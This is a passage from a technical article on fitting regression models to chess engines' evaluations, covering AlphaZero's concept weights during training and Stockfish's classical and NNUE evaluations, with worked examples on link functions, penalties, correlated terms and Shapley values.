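The value cannot go above 1, however, so there is little room left for a queen to show its full worth. The function atanh reverses tanh and recovers the sums from before the curve:

atanh(0.95) / atanh(0.20) = 1.832 / 0.203 ≈ 9.0

A regression with a tanh link would give the queen about nine times the pawn's weight, whereas a linear regression on the same values would give it 4.75 times.

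Fitting a straight line to the atanh of the engine's values can give different weights from fitting the tanh model to the values themselves. The values 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their atanh values are 2.65 and 3.80. Tiny differences between positions that are already won would therefore strongly affect the straight-line fit. The tanh model measures errors on the original scale, where these differences have little effect.

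The right link function depends on the target's scale. Centipawn scores aren't capped at 1, so a plain weighted sum can suit them, and Pálsson and Björnsson used one for Stockfish. Engines often convert centipawns to an expected score with a roughly logistic curve, but *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that each engine has its own version. An analyst who converts scores first should fit a model with a matching curve. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, converts an engine's scores to winning probabilities because SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, needs a bounded output.

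AlphaZero's value head ends by applying tanh to a sum of internal activations, which does not guarantee that tanh suits a sum of human concepts. The analyst can check the fit by sorting positions by the fitted sum w·c + b, dividing them into groups, and comparing the engine's average value in each group with the tanh curve.

### Absolute and squared error

McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimise the average absolute error, |v − v̂|. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, they report that squared error, (v − v̂)², systematically underestimated the piece weights. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both losses on Stockfish and found only slightly lower piece values with squared error. Both sets of piece values were close to the textbook ones.

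Positions with a pending recapture could explain the underestimate. If a model must give one prediction to a group of positions, squared error is smallest at their mean and absolute error at their median. Take ten positions with an extra pawn and ten with an extra queen. In nine of each ten, the network's value is 0.20 for the pawn or 0.95 for the queen. In the tenth, the opponent is about to win the piece back, and the value is 0. A tanh model with one weight per piece and no constant then gives:

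| Extra piece | Median value | Weight with absolute error | Mean value | Weight with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.18 | 0.182 |
| Queen | 0.95 | 1.832 | 0.855 | 1.274 |
| Queen ÷ pawn | | 9.0 | | 7.0 |

Both means are 10% below the medians, but the queen's weight falls by 30% and the pawn's by only 10%. The tanh curve is almost flat near 1, so a small drop in the prediction there requires a large drop in the sum. Tactics are one possible cause of the lower means, but any unusual feature can lower a value of 0.95 by a lot and raise it by at most 0.05, so the mean tends to lie below the median.

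This would also help explain why Pálsson and Björnsson, whose model had no tanh, saw a smaller effect. In the example, a linear model would lower both weights by 10% under squared error and leave their ratio unchanged. To test this explanation, an analyst could fit AlphaZero's values with both losses, then remove the positions with pending captures and refit. If the explanation is right, the gap between the two sets of weights should shrink.

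Absolute error is a poor choice when the target is the game result. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and a player wins 60% of games from some position and loses the rest, the average result is 0.2 but the median is 1. Absolute error would therefore favour predicting a certain win. Squared error, which Tomašev and colleagues used, and the likelihood in logistic regression both favour predicting the average.

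### When to add a lasso penalty

A model with five or six concepts and 100,000 positions has little need for a penalty. If the analyst instead used all 116 of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves, along with Stockfish's terms, a lasso penalty could produce a shorter list. The fit would then minimise

average |v − v̂| + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The analyst can use the validation positions to choose λ, as with the probes, but first needs to put the concepts on a common scale. The penalty depends on the size of each weight, so a change of units would change which concepts remain.

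When concepts are closely correlated, the choice among them can be arbitrary. Suppose two concepts are identical after scaling and their weights should sum to 0.8. Weights of 0.8 and 0, 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4 all give the same predictions and the same penalty, λ × 0.8. If the concepts are only nearly identical, chance variation in the sample can determine which one keeps its weight. A zero weight therefore doesn't show that the engine doesn't use a concept, because a correlated concept may have received the weight instead.

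A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, divides the weight more evenly. In the example, two weights of 0.4 give a sum of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while a single weight of 0.8 gives 0.8² = 0.64. But ridge rarely sets any weight to exactly zero, so the list of concepts stays long.

The lasso penalty also shrinks the weights that it doesn't set to zero. In the simplest case, a linear model with uncorrelated standardised concepts and half the average squared error as its loss, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.10, weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08 become 0.40, 0.20 and 0, so the ratio of the two largest weights rises from 1.67 to 2. Piece values are reported as ratios, so an analyst estimating them should leave the penalty out, or use it only to select concepts and then refit the selected concepts without it.

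### Correlated and missing concepts

Correlation among concepts also affects models without a penalty. Suppose that an engine's value is a weighted sum of two standardised concepts, perhaps material and mobility, with a correlation of 0.6. If the analyst fits a linear model with only the first concept, its slope also includes part of the second concept's effect:

slope of the first concept alone = w₁ + 0.6 × w₂

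Now suppose that training changes the true weights from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True weight of the first concept | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| True weight of the second concept | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Slope of the first concept alone | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 |

Material's own weight fell by 0.10, but its slope rose by 0.08. An analyst who looked only at the slope would conclude that the network now gave more weight to material, when the increase was in the weight it gave to mobility.

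Fitting both concepts together recovers the true weights in this example, but with some loss of precision. For a given amount of noise, a correlation of r between the concepts multiplies the standard error of each weight by 1/√(1 − r²), which is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.6 and 3.2 for 0.95. With 100,000 positions, a factor of 1.25 hardly matters, but the weights of very highly correlated concepts can still vary a lot from one sample to the next.

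No list of concepts is complete, so some of this borrowing always remains. When Pav added terms for passed pawns, the ordinary pawn fell from 67.6 to 56.1 rating points, while the knight and bishop stayed at 195 and 214. Both pawn values are correct, but the first is the average value of an extra pawn, including its chance of being a passed pawn, and the second is the value of an extra pawn when the number and advancement of passed pawns stay the same. In the larger model, a passed pawn one step from promotion gets a bonus of 140 points, which makes it worth about as much as a knight.

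Pálsson and Björnsson measured each concept's importance with Shapley values as well as weights. A concept's Shapley value is its average contribution to R² over all the orders in which the analyst could add the concepts to the model. For two concepts, this is

Shapley value of the first = ½ × [R²(first alone) + R²(both) − R²(second alone)]

If the engine's value has a variance of 1 at both checkpoints in the example, the first concept's Shapley value rises from 0.31 at the earlier one to 0.34 at the later one, even though its true weight falls. This happens because the two concepts are correlated, and the first gets credit for part of the second's growing influence. Shapley values avoid an arbitrary choice of order, but they measure how much a concept helps to predict the engine's value, not the concept's own weight.

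### Checking the weights

Analysts can first check the weights by repeating the fit on other samples. McGrath and colleagues trained three AlphaZero networks from different random starting points, drew three samples for each, and reported 95% confidence intervals for the average weights. With only one network, the analyst can still repeatedly draw whole games at random with replacement, refitting the model each time to all the sampled positions from the drawn games. Positions from the same game tend to share errors, so drawing them independently would make the intervals too narrow.

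Resampling does not account for the analyst's choices, and Pav's capture filter shows how much those can matter. Refitting with stricter and looser filters, at different stages of the game and with both losses, would reveal a range of weights worth reporting.

The concept list needs the same treatment, and the analyst can leave out one concept at a time and add plausible missing ones, such as passed pawns. If the weight of mobility halves when space enters the model, the analyst cannot reliably separate their effects from the data. Press and Golubev also tested whether their fitted models could choose between continuations. For each of 100 new starting positions, they compared eight pairs of continuations. Each pair had one continuation after Stockfish's best move and one after a weaker move, and they counted how often the model scored the better one higher. Models whose concepts generalized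 better to unseen positions agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

For a model with a lasso penalty, the analyst should repeat the resampling at several values of λ, including zero, and count how often each concept keeps a nonzero weight. If material keeps one in every fit, while some fits keep only mobility and others only space, the data support a weight for material and a shared weight for mobility and space.

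## How AlphaZero's concept weights change during training

McGrath and colleagues fitted both value regressions, one on piece counts and one on six Stockfish terms, to checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from training runs of a million steps. Each step adjusts the network to fit 4,096 positions from recent games that AlphaZero played against itself. These positions come from the latest million, with at most 30 from any one game. After every 1,000 steps, the newest network starts playing the games. The first checkpoints have therefore learned from almost random games, and later ones from games between much stronger players.

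The 2021 preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, and a 2022 journal article both report the results. The value regressions in the journal article cover all three trained networks. McGrath and colleagues also repeated the probes on a second network, so both methods have results from more than one training run.

### Piece values

In the regression on piece counts, the weights relative to the pawn approach the conventional values after about 128,000 steps, roughly an eighth of the way through training. Any accurate predictor of results would produce similar ratios, so the ratios don't show how the value head arrives at them.

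Ratios from the earliest checkpoints are hard to interpret because the pawn's weight is still close to zero, so a small error in it changes them a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pawn's weight is 0.02 and the queen's is 0.10. The queen is then worth 5 pawns, but if the pawn's weight were 0.01 lower, the queen would be worth 10. Once the weights have grown to 0.20 and 1.80, the same difference changes the queen's value only from 9 pawns to about 9.5. Some of the early movement in the ratios could therefore be noise.

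Noise is less likely to explain changes in the weights after the first 30,000 steps, by which time McGrath and colleagues consider the importance of material largely learned. The network seems to first learn to favour the player with more material, then take much longer to learn how much each piece is worth.

### The six Stockfish terms

The two accounts describe the growth of the six weights in the second regression somewhat differently:

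| Term | 2021 preprint | 2022 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Counts by 16,000 steps | Differs significantly from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats and mobility | Count from 32,000 steps onwards | Significant only after 8,000 steps, with a substantial rise from 32,000 |
| Space | Late and weak | Differs significantly from zero at 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Small negative weight | Very small weight at 32,000 steps, then back to about zero |

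The accounts disagree mostly because they measure different things. A weight can differ significantly from zero and still be too small to matter, especially with 100,000 positions in each fit. Space could therefore be among the first terms to reach significance and still contribute little to the value. The material weight first differs significantly from zero at 2,000 steps and is large enough to notice by 16,000.

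For imbalance, the accounts differ on the weight itself. Imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board, so a small negative weight on imbalance could correct a slight overestimate from material. The negative weight in the preprint therefore probably doesn't mean that the network scores favourable combinations of pieces as bad. The value head probably doesn't use imbalance directly, since McGrath and colleagues could not recover it from the last layer before the heads.

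None of the untrained network's six weights differs significantly from zero, so the later weights come from training rather than from the network's structure or the choice of positions.

The confidence intervals need some care because the nine fits behind them are not independent. The three fits to each network share that network's peculiarities. A 95% interval would extend 0.77 standard deviations on either side of the average for nine independent fits, but 2.48 for three independent fits with the same spread. The right width depends on how much of the variation lies between networks, and it matters most for claims about when a small weight first becomes significant.

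The rise from 32,000 steps onwards is better supported, because probe accuracy changes at about the same time. For many concepts, it stays low in every layer until around 32,000 steps and then climbs quickly through the first half of the network. Information about mobility or king safety therefore becomes easier to read from the activations at about the time it starts to help predict the value.

The exact order within this period is less clear. In one passage of the journal article, McGrath and colleagues write that mobility arrives gradually between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, together with material. In another, they write that its weight increases substantially only from 32,000. Both could be true if the weight starts small and grows. They also caution in the preprint that the timing depends on the training settings, so 32,000 steps is not a general threshold for learning chess.

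### How far the material weight falls

According to an article on the chess site ChessBase, published when the preprint came out in November 2021, material emerges early but "decreases in importance later in training" as king safety and other sophisticated concepts become more important. The article gives no figure for the decrease. The text of the journal article describes only material's early arrival and the later growth of the other terms.

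"Importance" could also mean either a concept's weight or its share of the total weight. Suppose material's weight stays at 0.50 while the combined weight of king safety, threats and mobility grows from 0.10 to 0.50. Material's share falls from 83% to 50%, but an extra unit of material still adds as much to the weighted sum as before. If material's own weight fell to 0.40, the network's output would have become less sensitive to material, at least as the regression measures it.

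The evidence that the weights on subtler concepts grow is much stronger than the evidence that material's weight declines. The growth appears in both accounts and in fits to three networks, whereas the only evidence for the decline is a verbal description of the earlier results, without a figure for its size.

### Games between checkpoints

Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, compared checkpoints from a single training run by studying the games they played against each other, 100 per pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing the paper's other results, so the graphs of the concept weights could not have influenced them.

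| Pairing | Wins, draws and losses for the later checkpoint | Main difference, according to Kramnik |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 steps | 100, 0, 0 | Judgement of material |
| 32,000 and 64,000 steps | 79, 20, 1 | King safety in imbalanced positions |
| 64,000 and 128,000 steps | 52, 20, 8 | Knowing which attacks will succeed |

The last row adds up to only 80 games, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong or some games are missing.

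Kramnik found that the checkpoint at 16,000 steps had a crude sense of material. It misjudged material in complicated positions, entered bad exchanges and lost games as a result. The checkpoint at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material but underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. By 64,000 steps, AlphaZero handled attacks and sacrifices better, though Kramnik also thought it was somewhat stronger in every respect.

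This order matches the regression well. Material is largely in place by 30,000 steps, and the weight of king safety rises substantially from 32,000 onwards, which includes the period when Kramnik saw king safety improve most. This agreement is useful because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The regression depends on Stockfish's definitions, whereas Kramnik could recognise an unsafe king without them.

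Kramnik's comparison is also limited because it is one expert's reading of games from one training run. AlphaZero's moves depend on its search and policy head as well as its value head, so a checkpoint might lose a piece because its policy head gave the right defence a low probability, even if its value head rated the resulting positions correctly. A player who loses every game will also usually lose material, whatever the original mistake was.

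The third pairing is the most relevant to the supposed decline in the importance of material. When the 64,000-step checkpoint sacrificed material for an attack, the 128,000-step checkpoint sometimes accepted the sacrifice, defended well, kept the extra material and won. This suggests that AlphaZero still valued material but became better at judging when an attack outweighs a material deficit, which would allow the weight of king safety to grow without any fall in the weight of material.

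### The timing of opening knowledge

As a second comparison, the policy head of an untrained network gives roughly equal probabilities to White's 20 possible first moves, and these change little during the first 25,000 steps. The probabilities of moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn forward two squares, both popular human choices, then rise sharply. Against the king's pawn move, the four replies that human players choose most often start with a combined probability of 20%, as expected for four moves out of 20. Their combined probability grows to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

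McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero discovers piece values first and that this knowledge then helps it recognise good openings. A sensible opening develops the pieces, so a growing weight for mobility could plausibly help too. But several concept weights and probe accuracies rise in the same period, and a shared cause could drive all of them. Researchers could test the connection by changing the training settings so that the material weight rises earlier or later. If opening knowledge depends on piece values, the change in openings should also come earlier or later.

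ChessBase called the change in concept weights "surprisingly human-like", because beginners also count pieces before they learn the finer points of a position. Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, also saw some similarity to human learning. AlphaZero's openings developed quite differently, however, because it began with every move and narrowed its choices, while human players nearly always began with the king's pawn in early recorded games and added alternatives over the centuries.

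The training runs also differ from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black has two main third moves that many experts consider equally good. Two of four fully trained networks gave one of these moves about 90% of the probability, and the remaining two gave the other move more than 85%. Networks with similar concept weights can therefore choose quite different moves.

### Other explanations for a falling material weight

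If the material weight does fall after its early rise, the natural interpretation is that the network comes to rely less on material and more on subtler features. The growth of the other terms and Kramnik's assessments support the idea that it relies more on subtler features, but the claim that it relies less on material needs more evidence, because a fitted weight can fall for several other reasons.

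**A change of scale.** The whole range of the network's values may shrink or stretch during training. Suppose that material's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 while king safety's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. No single factor can produce both changes. But the network might have multiplied everything by 0.8, while king safety grew from 0.10 to 0.25 before the multiplication:

0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40

0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

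In that case, material would have kept the same weight relative to any term that had not changed. The piece values can't show such a shift because they are ratios.

An analyst can test for a pure change of scale by fitting the later checkpoint with the earlier checkpoint's weights, all multiplied by one number k:

v̂ = tanh(k × (w·c + b))

If this model predicts new positions as well as one with six free weights, only the scale of the weights has changed, not the mixture of concepts. If it predicts worse, the analyst can free one weight at a time. If freeing king safety alone makes the predictions equally good, the fall in material's weight is part of a general shrinkage, and only king safety has changed in relative importance.

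A concept's weight can partly reflect other concepts that are correlated with it or missing from the model. Every fit includes all six terms, so none of the weights is distorted by leaving out another of the six. But the model has no terms for some other concepts, such as passed pawns or the long-term pressure that a player may get in return for a sacrifice.

If the regression omits such pressure, the fitted material weight could fall even if the network's treatment of material stayed the same. In human games, the side with less material tends to have this kind of compensation. An early checkpoint may give it no weight. If a later one does give it weight, it will rate some positions with less material more highly, and the regression will attribute part of this change to material. For example, if the correlation between material and the omitted compensation is −0.3, and the weight of compensation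 rises from 0 to 0.30, a linear fit would show the material weight falling from 0.50 to 0.41.

This explanation fits Kramnik's account, in which sacrifices for an attack become important after 32,000 steps. To test it, an analyst could add terms for passed pawns, pawn structure and the main forms of compensation, then refit every checkpoint. A second fit could use a balanced sample of positions in which material has almost no correlation with the other terms. If the material weight fell just as far in both fits, shared weight would be a poor explanation.

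McGrath and colleagues took their definition of material from Stockfish 8 so that readers could compare their results with *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan about AlphaZero's chess. In the preprint, they acknowledge that this standard is arbitrary. For example, Stockfish's material term adjusts a piece's value according to its square, and AlphaZero may come to value those squares differently.

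A growing mismatch would lower the weight by itself. Suppose that the network has its own measure of material, which always has a weight of 0.50. If both measures have a standard deviation of 1, a linear regression on Stockfish's measure alone gives

fitted weight = 0.50 × correlation between the two measures

When the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the fitted weight falls from 0.475 to 0.40.

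The probe results give some support to this explanation. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Its threats score becomes easier to predict at first, then harder as AlphaZero improves. The piece values settle near their conventional ratios, so the network does not seem to have adopted unusual relative values for the pieces. The adjustments for squares are a more likely source of disagreement. But the probe results also fit the authors' interpretation, because if the value head relied less on material, the later layers would need to preserve less information about it.

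Splitting Stockfish's material term into plain piece counts and a separate score for the squares pieces occupy would help explain the apparent decline in material's weight. The analyst could keep the other five terms and refit the regression at each checkpoint. If the weights of the piece counts stayed level while the weight of the square score fell, the decline would mostly reflect a disagreement about where pieces belong. Repeating the regression with another engine's terms would show whether the other five trends also depend on Stockfish 8.

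The regression uses positions from human games, which AlphaZero was not trained on. Early checkpoints had learned from nearly random play, where a castled king behind an intact row of pawns must be rare, so their low weights for king safety could partly reflect unfamiliar positions. These positions probably become more familiar as the self-play games improve, so AlphaZero could seem to learn a concept later than it did.

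Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because material already has a detectable weight on the same human positions at 2,000 steps. To measure the effect of unfamiliarity, an analyst could collect self-play positions at 16,000 and 128,000 steps, have both checkpoints evaluate both sets, and use the same standard deviations for scaling in all four fits. Comparing the fits would show whether the weights change mainly with the network or with the choice of positions.

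The value head learns to predict the results of AlphaZero's own games, and what decides those games changes as the players improve. An exposed king may hardly matter when neither player can carry out an attack, so a low weight for king safety at 8,000 steps could be an accurate estimate for players at that level. Material could also become less decisive later, if stronger players often drew when a pawn down.

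To test this, an analyst could have each checkpoint play many games against itself from each human position used in the regression, then fit the six terms to the average results. These weights would show how much each concept affects the outcome at that level of play. If material's weight fell by the same amount in this fit as in the fit to the value head, the value head's weight would reflect a real change in the network's games. If it fell only in the fit to the value head, the network would have begun to underrate material, or its measure of material would have moved away from Stockfish's.

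## Checking the method against an evaluation whose formula is known

An analyst can check the regression method on Stockfish's classical evaluation, because it is a sum of named terms and anyone can read the formula in the source code. The same check is impossible for AlphaZero, because nobody knows its correct concept weights. Regressing Stockfish's evaluation on its terms, computed for many positions, should recover the formula. A poor fit would point to a mistake, such as a reversed sign when Black is to move.

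In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson ran this regression on Stockfish's classical evaluation, which has a known formula, and then on its neural evaluation, whose formula does not contain the same terms. They used Stockfish 14.1, the latest release at the time, which could evaluate any position with either one. Repeating the comparison requires a similarly old version, since current ones no longer include the classical evaluation.

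### Stockfish's neural evaluation

The neural evaluation is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu invented the design in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Stockfish's developers adopted it two years later. In Stockfish's first large test, the NNUE version scored about 63% against the version with the classical evaluation over 60,000 games.

The network's input is two lists of yes-or-no features, one for each king. Each feature combines that king's square with the type and square of another piece. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes the first version, which has 41,024 features in each list. An input layer with 10.5 million weights turns each list into 256 numbers, and three small layers with 17,500 weights in total turn those numbers into a score. A typical move changes only two or three features in each list, so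 the engine can update the 256 numbers instead of recomputing them.

Stockfish 14.1 has a more elaborate version, with eight sets of later layers, and the engine picks one based on the number of pieces on the board. It also has a direct path from the input to the output, which adds up learned values for pieces on particular squares. The classical material term does something similar, so material has a rough counterpart in the network's structure, unlike king safety or space.

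NNUE is much smaller and shallower than AlphaZero's network. It also learns to reproduce scores that an engine computed by searching, rather than the results of games. For this reason, *Chess AI* (2021) calls it a "search depth multiplier". The first networks learned from Stockfish's own search scores. For version 14, Stockfish's developers combined billions of these scores with billions of positions that Leela Chess Zero had evaluated.

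### Fitting the thirteen terms

For each of their 100,000 positions from Leela Chess Zero's dataset, Pálsson and Björnsson recorded the two evaluations, made without search, and the phase-weighted values of the 13 classical terms. These include the six terms from the AlphaZero regression, passed pawns, and one term each for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The last term, "winnable", lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as those where each player has one bishop, on opposite colours.

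In the classical evaluation, every term has a weight of 1.0 because the developers built the tuning into the terms. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a linear model by ordinary least squares.

Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives the fit for each evaluation:

| Evaluation | R² with the 13 terms |
|---|---|
| Classical | 0.999 |
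| NNUE | 0.497 |

The regression explains 99.9% of the variation in the classical evaluation. The remaining 0.1% may come from small steps outside the sum, such as rounding. The same terms explain only about half of the variation in NNUE's evaluation, even though the fit could choose any weights. The fitted weights differ most for winnable, space and king safety, which all have lower weights for NNUE.

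A high R² mainly confirms the weights of the terms that vary most. The term for queens accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in the classical evaluation, so a badly wrong weight on it would hardly lower R². An analyst using this test should also compare each weight with 1.0.

### Piece values and simpler concepts

A second regression used only the differences in piece counts. The study plots the resulting piece values but does not give exact figures. The values from the classical evaluation are slightly higher than the textbook values, especially for the queen, and those from NNUE are slightly lower.

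Pálsson infers that NNUE puts less weight on the pieces and more on other factors, such as their positions. But these piece values are ratios to the pawn's value, so a higher weight for the pawn would also lower them. The ratios fall in both evaluations as pieces leave the board, just as they did in Pav's human games.

This regression has no exact right answer, even for the classical evaluation. In Stockfish's material term, a piece's value depends on its square and the stage of the game, so the formula contains no single number for the rook.

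A third regression, on NNUE alone, used the piece counts, five of the Stockfish terms and a set of yes-or-no concepts. With the other concepts held equal, NNUE's score was higher for a player who had the bishop pair, rooks that protected each other, control of a file without pawns, or an opponent with doubled pawns (two on the same file). Chess books teach all of these advantages, and none of them is a separate input to NNUE.

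### Importance as the average gain in fit

Weights show how much the prediction changes with each term, but not how much of the evaluation's variation a term accounts for. To measure that, Pálsson and Björnsson used Shapley values, which average a term's gain in R² over all the orders of adding the terms, with a new fit after each addition. For any number of terms, the formula groups the orders by the set S of terms that come before term i:

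importance of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ R²(S and i) − R²(S) ]

Here n is the number of terms and |S| is the number of terms in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the terms in S come before i, and the second is how much i then adds to the fit.

Thirteen terms can be ordered in about 6.2 billion ways, so Pálsson and Björnsson averaged over a random sample of orders. An exact calculation is also practical, because those orders involve only 2¹³ = 8,192 different sets of terms, and fitting each set by least squares takes very little time.

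Suppose that an evaluation is the sum of just two terms, material and king safety, each with a weight of 1. Material has a standard deviation of 2 pawns, king safety has one of 1 pawn, and their correlation is 0.5. Material alone then gives an R² of 0.893, king safety alone gives 0.571, and both together give 1. The gains are:

| Order | Gain from material | Gain from king safety |
|---|---|---|
| Material first | 0.893 | 1 − 0.893 = 0.107 |
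| King safety first | 1 − 0.571 = 0.429 | 0.571 |
| Average | 0.661 | 0.339 |

The two averages add up to 1, the R² of the full model. Although their weights are equal, material is about twice as important as king safety because it varies more from position to position. The same happens in Stockfish, where material can reach thousands of centipawns while most other terms stay much smaller.

The example also shows how the measure handles correlated terms. King safety predicts part of what material predicts. Whichever term comes first is credited with this shared part, and averaging over the two orders divides it equally. The equal division is a convention, because the data can't show how much of the shared part belongs to each term. Without the correlation, the importances would have been 0.8 and 0.2.

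Because of this sharing, a term can have some importance even if the evaluation doesn't use it. Suppose the evaluation in the example were material alone. King safety would still predict it with an R² of 0.25, because the two are correlated. King safety's gain would be 0.25 when it came first and 0 when it came second, so its importance would be 0.125 despite a true weight of zero.

A term with no effect on the evaluation can still get a nonzero Shapley value here, because the calculation refits a regression and measures how well each set of terms predicts the evaluation. Pálsson lists it as an advantage of Shapley values that a feature with no effect on the model's prediction gets a value of zero, but this applies when the calculation changes the inputs of the model under study.

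### Which terms matter more or less in NNUE

Pálsson and Björnsson report the following importances. The last column shows each NNUE value divided by the NNUE total of 0.749. The classical values already add up to 1.

| Term | Classical | NNUE | NNUE, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 0.550 |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.250 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
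| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Rooks | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Pawns | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Bishops | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Knights | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Queens | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The importances in the NNUE column add up to 0.749, but the reported R² of the full model is 0.497. The two should be equal, as they are for the classical evaluation. Averaging over a sample of orders can't explain the gap, since the gains within every single order add up to the full R². The two figures must come from different positions or different models, or one of them is wrong. The ranking of the terms is therefore safer to rely on than the absolute values.

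Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material than the classical evaluation does. Material's importance is lower for NNUE, at 0.412 against 0.573, but so is nearly every other term's, because the terms fit NNUE less well overall. As a share of the total, material is almost the same, at 55% against 57%. The shares of passed pawns and of the "winnable" term are each more than half again as large for NNUE, while king safety's share is smaller, at 2.5% against 8.6%.

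Winnable has a lower weight in NNUE than in the classical evaluation but a higher importance. This could happen in at least two ways. If NNUE's scores covered a narrower range, all the weights would shrink, but R² and the importances would stay the same. Winnable also depends on which player is ahead, so it is probably correlated with material, and the regression would then split their shared effect between them. Neither explanation requires NNUE to contain anything like Stockfish's winnable formula.

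### King safety and threats

Pálsson and Björnsson propose that NNUE has learned a different and better way to evaluate king safety, although the low importance of king safety could suggest that it largely ignores the king. They base this mainly on positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which player had a clear advantage. In two examples, the classical evaluation favours the attacker mainly because of king safety, while NNUE correctly gives the defender a slight edge. They found that the classical formula often exaggerates the danger when a rook or queen can immediately attack the king.

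Their probes fit this explanation. They used ridge regression to predict each term from the network's input, then from the output of its first hidden layer. Every term was easier to predict from the layer's output, and the R² for winnable more than quadrupled. King safety and threats were the hardest to predict, and material was the easiest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe can miss information that a small network stores in compressed form. Pálsson demonstrated this with another network, trained to compress and reconstruct chess positions. As it learned to pass on more information about the queen, only a non-linear probe detected the increase.

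Other disagreements involved threats that take several moves to carry out. In one position, White can attack two pieces at once with a knight move. In another, Black can promote a pawn with check and win. NNUE's score already favours the right player in both, while the classical evaluation would need a search to find the threat. Stockfish's threats term, which scores immediate attacks on weak pieces, has an importance of only 0.004 for NNUE, a third of its value for the classical evaluation. This low importance means that the term's formula predicts little of NNUE's score, but NNUE can still respond to threats that the formula misses.

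Researchers had seen similar tactical abilities in AlphaZero and attributed them to the fact that it learned to predict moves as well as values. NNUE predicts only a value, so Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a network can learn such tactics without learning to predict moves. Search still played a part, because it produced the scores that NNUE learned from. If a knight is about to win a rook, the search score includes the rook, and a network trained on enough such scores can learn to recognise the pattern.

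The examples can't show how much of the low R² comes from threats, because Pálsson and Björnsson chose them by inspecting positions where the evaluations clearly disagreed and don't report how often each kind of disagreement occurred. To estimate this, an analyst could have Stockfish search each position to a moderate depth with the classical evaluation, then fit the 13 terms to the search scores. These scores would add look-ahead but no new chess knowledge. If R² fell from 0.999 to about 0.5, look-ahead alone could explain a gap as large as NNUE's. If it fell only to 0.9, most of NNUE's gap would probably come from differences in how it judges positions.

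The balance may also have changed in newer versions. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. A network with these inputs has to infer less about the position than the one in version 14.1.

### How far the test supports other regressions

The result for the classical evaluation shows that the analysts computed the terms correctly and that 100,000 positions contain enough variation to fit them. But the test was easy because the list of terms was complete, the true formula was linear, and the target had almost no noise. Correlated terms cause little trouble under these conditions. For NNUE, half the variation is unexplained, so the standard errors of the weights would be roughly twenty times larger if its evaluations had the same spread as the classical ones.

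An incomplete list is a more serious problem. In the two-term example, a regression on material alone has a high R² of 0.893, but it gives material a weight of 1.25 when the true weight is 1. To see how large such errors are in practice, an analyst could fit the classical evaluation with only the six terms that the AlphaZero study used and measure how far each weight moves from 1.0. The seven missing terms, which include winnable and passed pawns, have a combined importance of 0.210.

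The same approach can test the tanh model. An analyst could convert each classical score E, in pawns, to tanh(E/4), then fit a tanh regression with absolute error to the converted scores. With all 13 terms, every weight should be 0.25. The errors from a fit with only six terms would show how much to trust a similar regression on a network whose formula nobody knows.

Even a close fit to NNUE would not have shown that the network computes Stockfish's terms. Its early versions learned from searches that used the classical evaluation, so they could resemble that evaluation just by reproducing its scores. With an R² of 0.497, no weighted sum of the 13 terms comes close to NNUE's score, but the network could still combine some of them non-linearly or use weights that change with the number of pieces. Fitting each of the eight piece-count ranges separately would test whether the weights change.

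The 0.497 figure also does not predict how well the terms would fit AlphaZero, because the differences in size, training and output scale could raise or lower the fit.

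## Measuring what the regression leaves unexplained

Thirteen Stockfish terms reproduce the classical evaluation almost exactly but explain only about half the variation in NNUE's evaluation. The size of the unexplained part matters even more for AlphaZero's network, because an analyst can't check the regression weights against a known formula.

### Held-out fit

Two numbers describe how well a value regression predicts positions that the fit did not use:

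R² = 1 − sum of (v − v̂)² / sum of (v − v̄)²

mean absolute error = average of |v − v̂|

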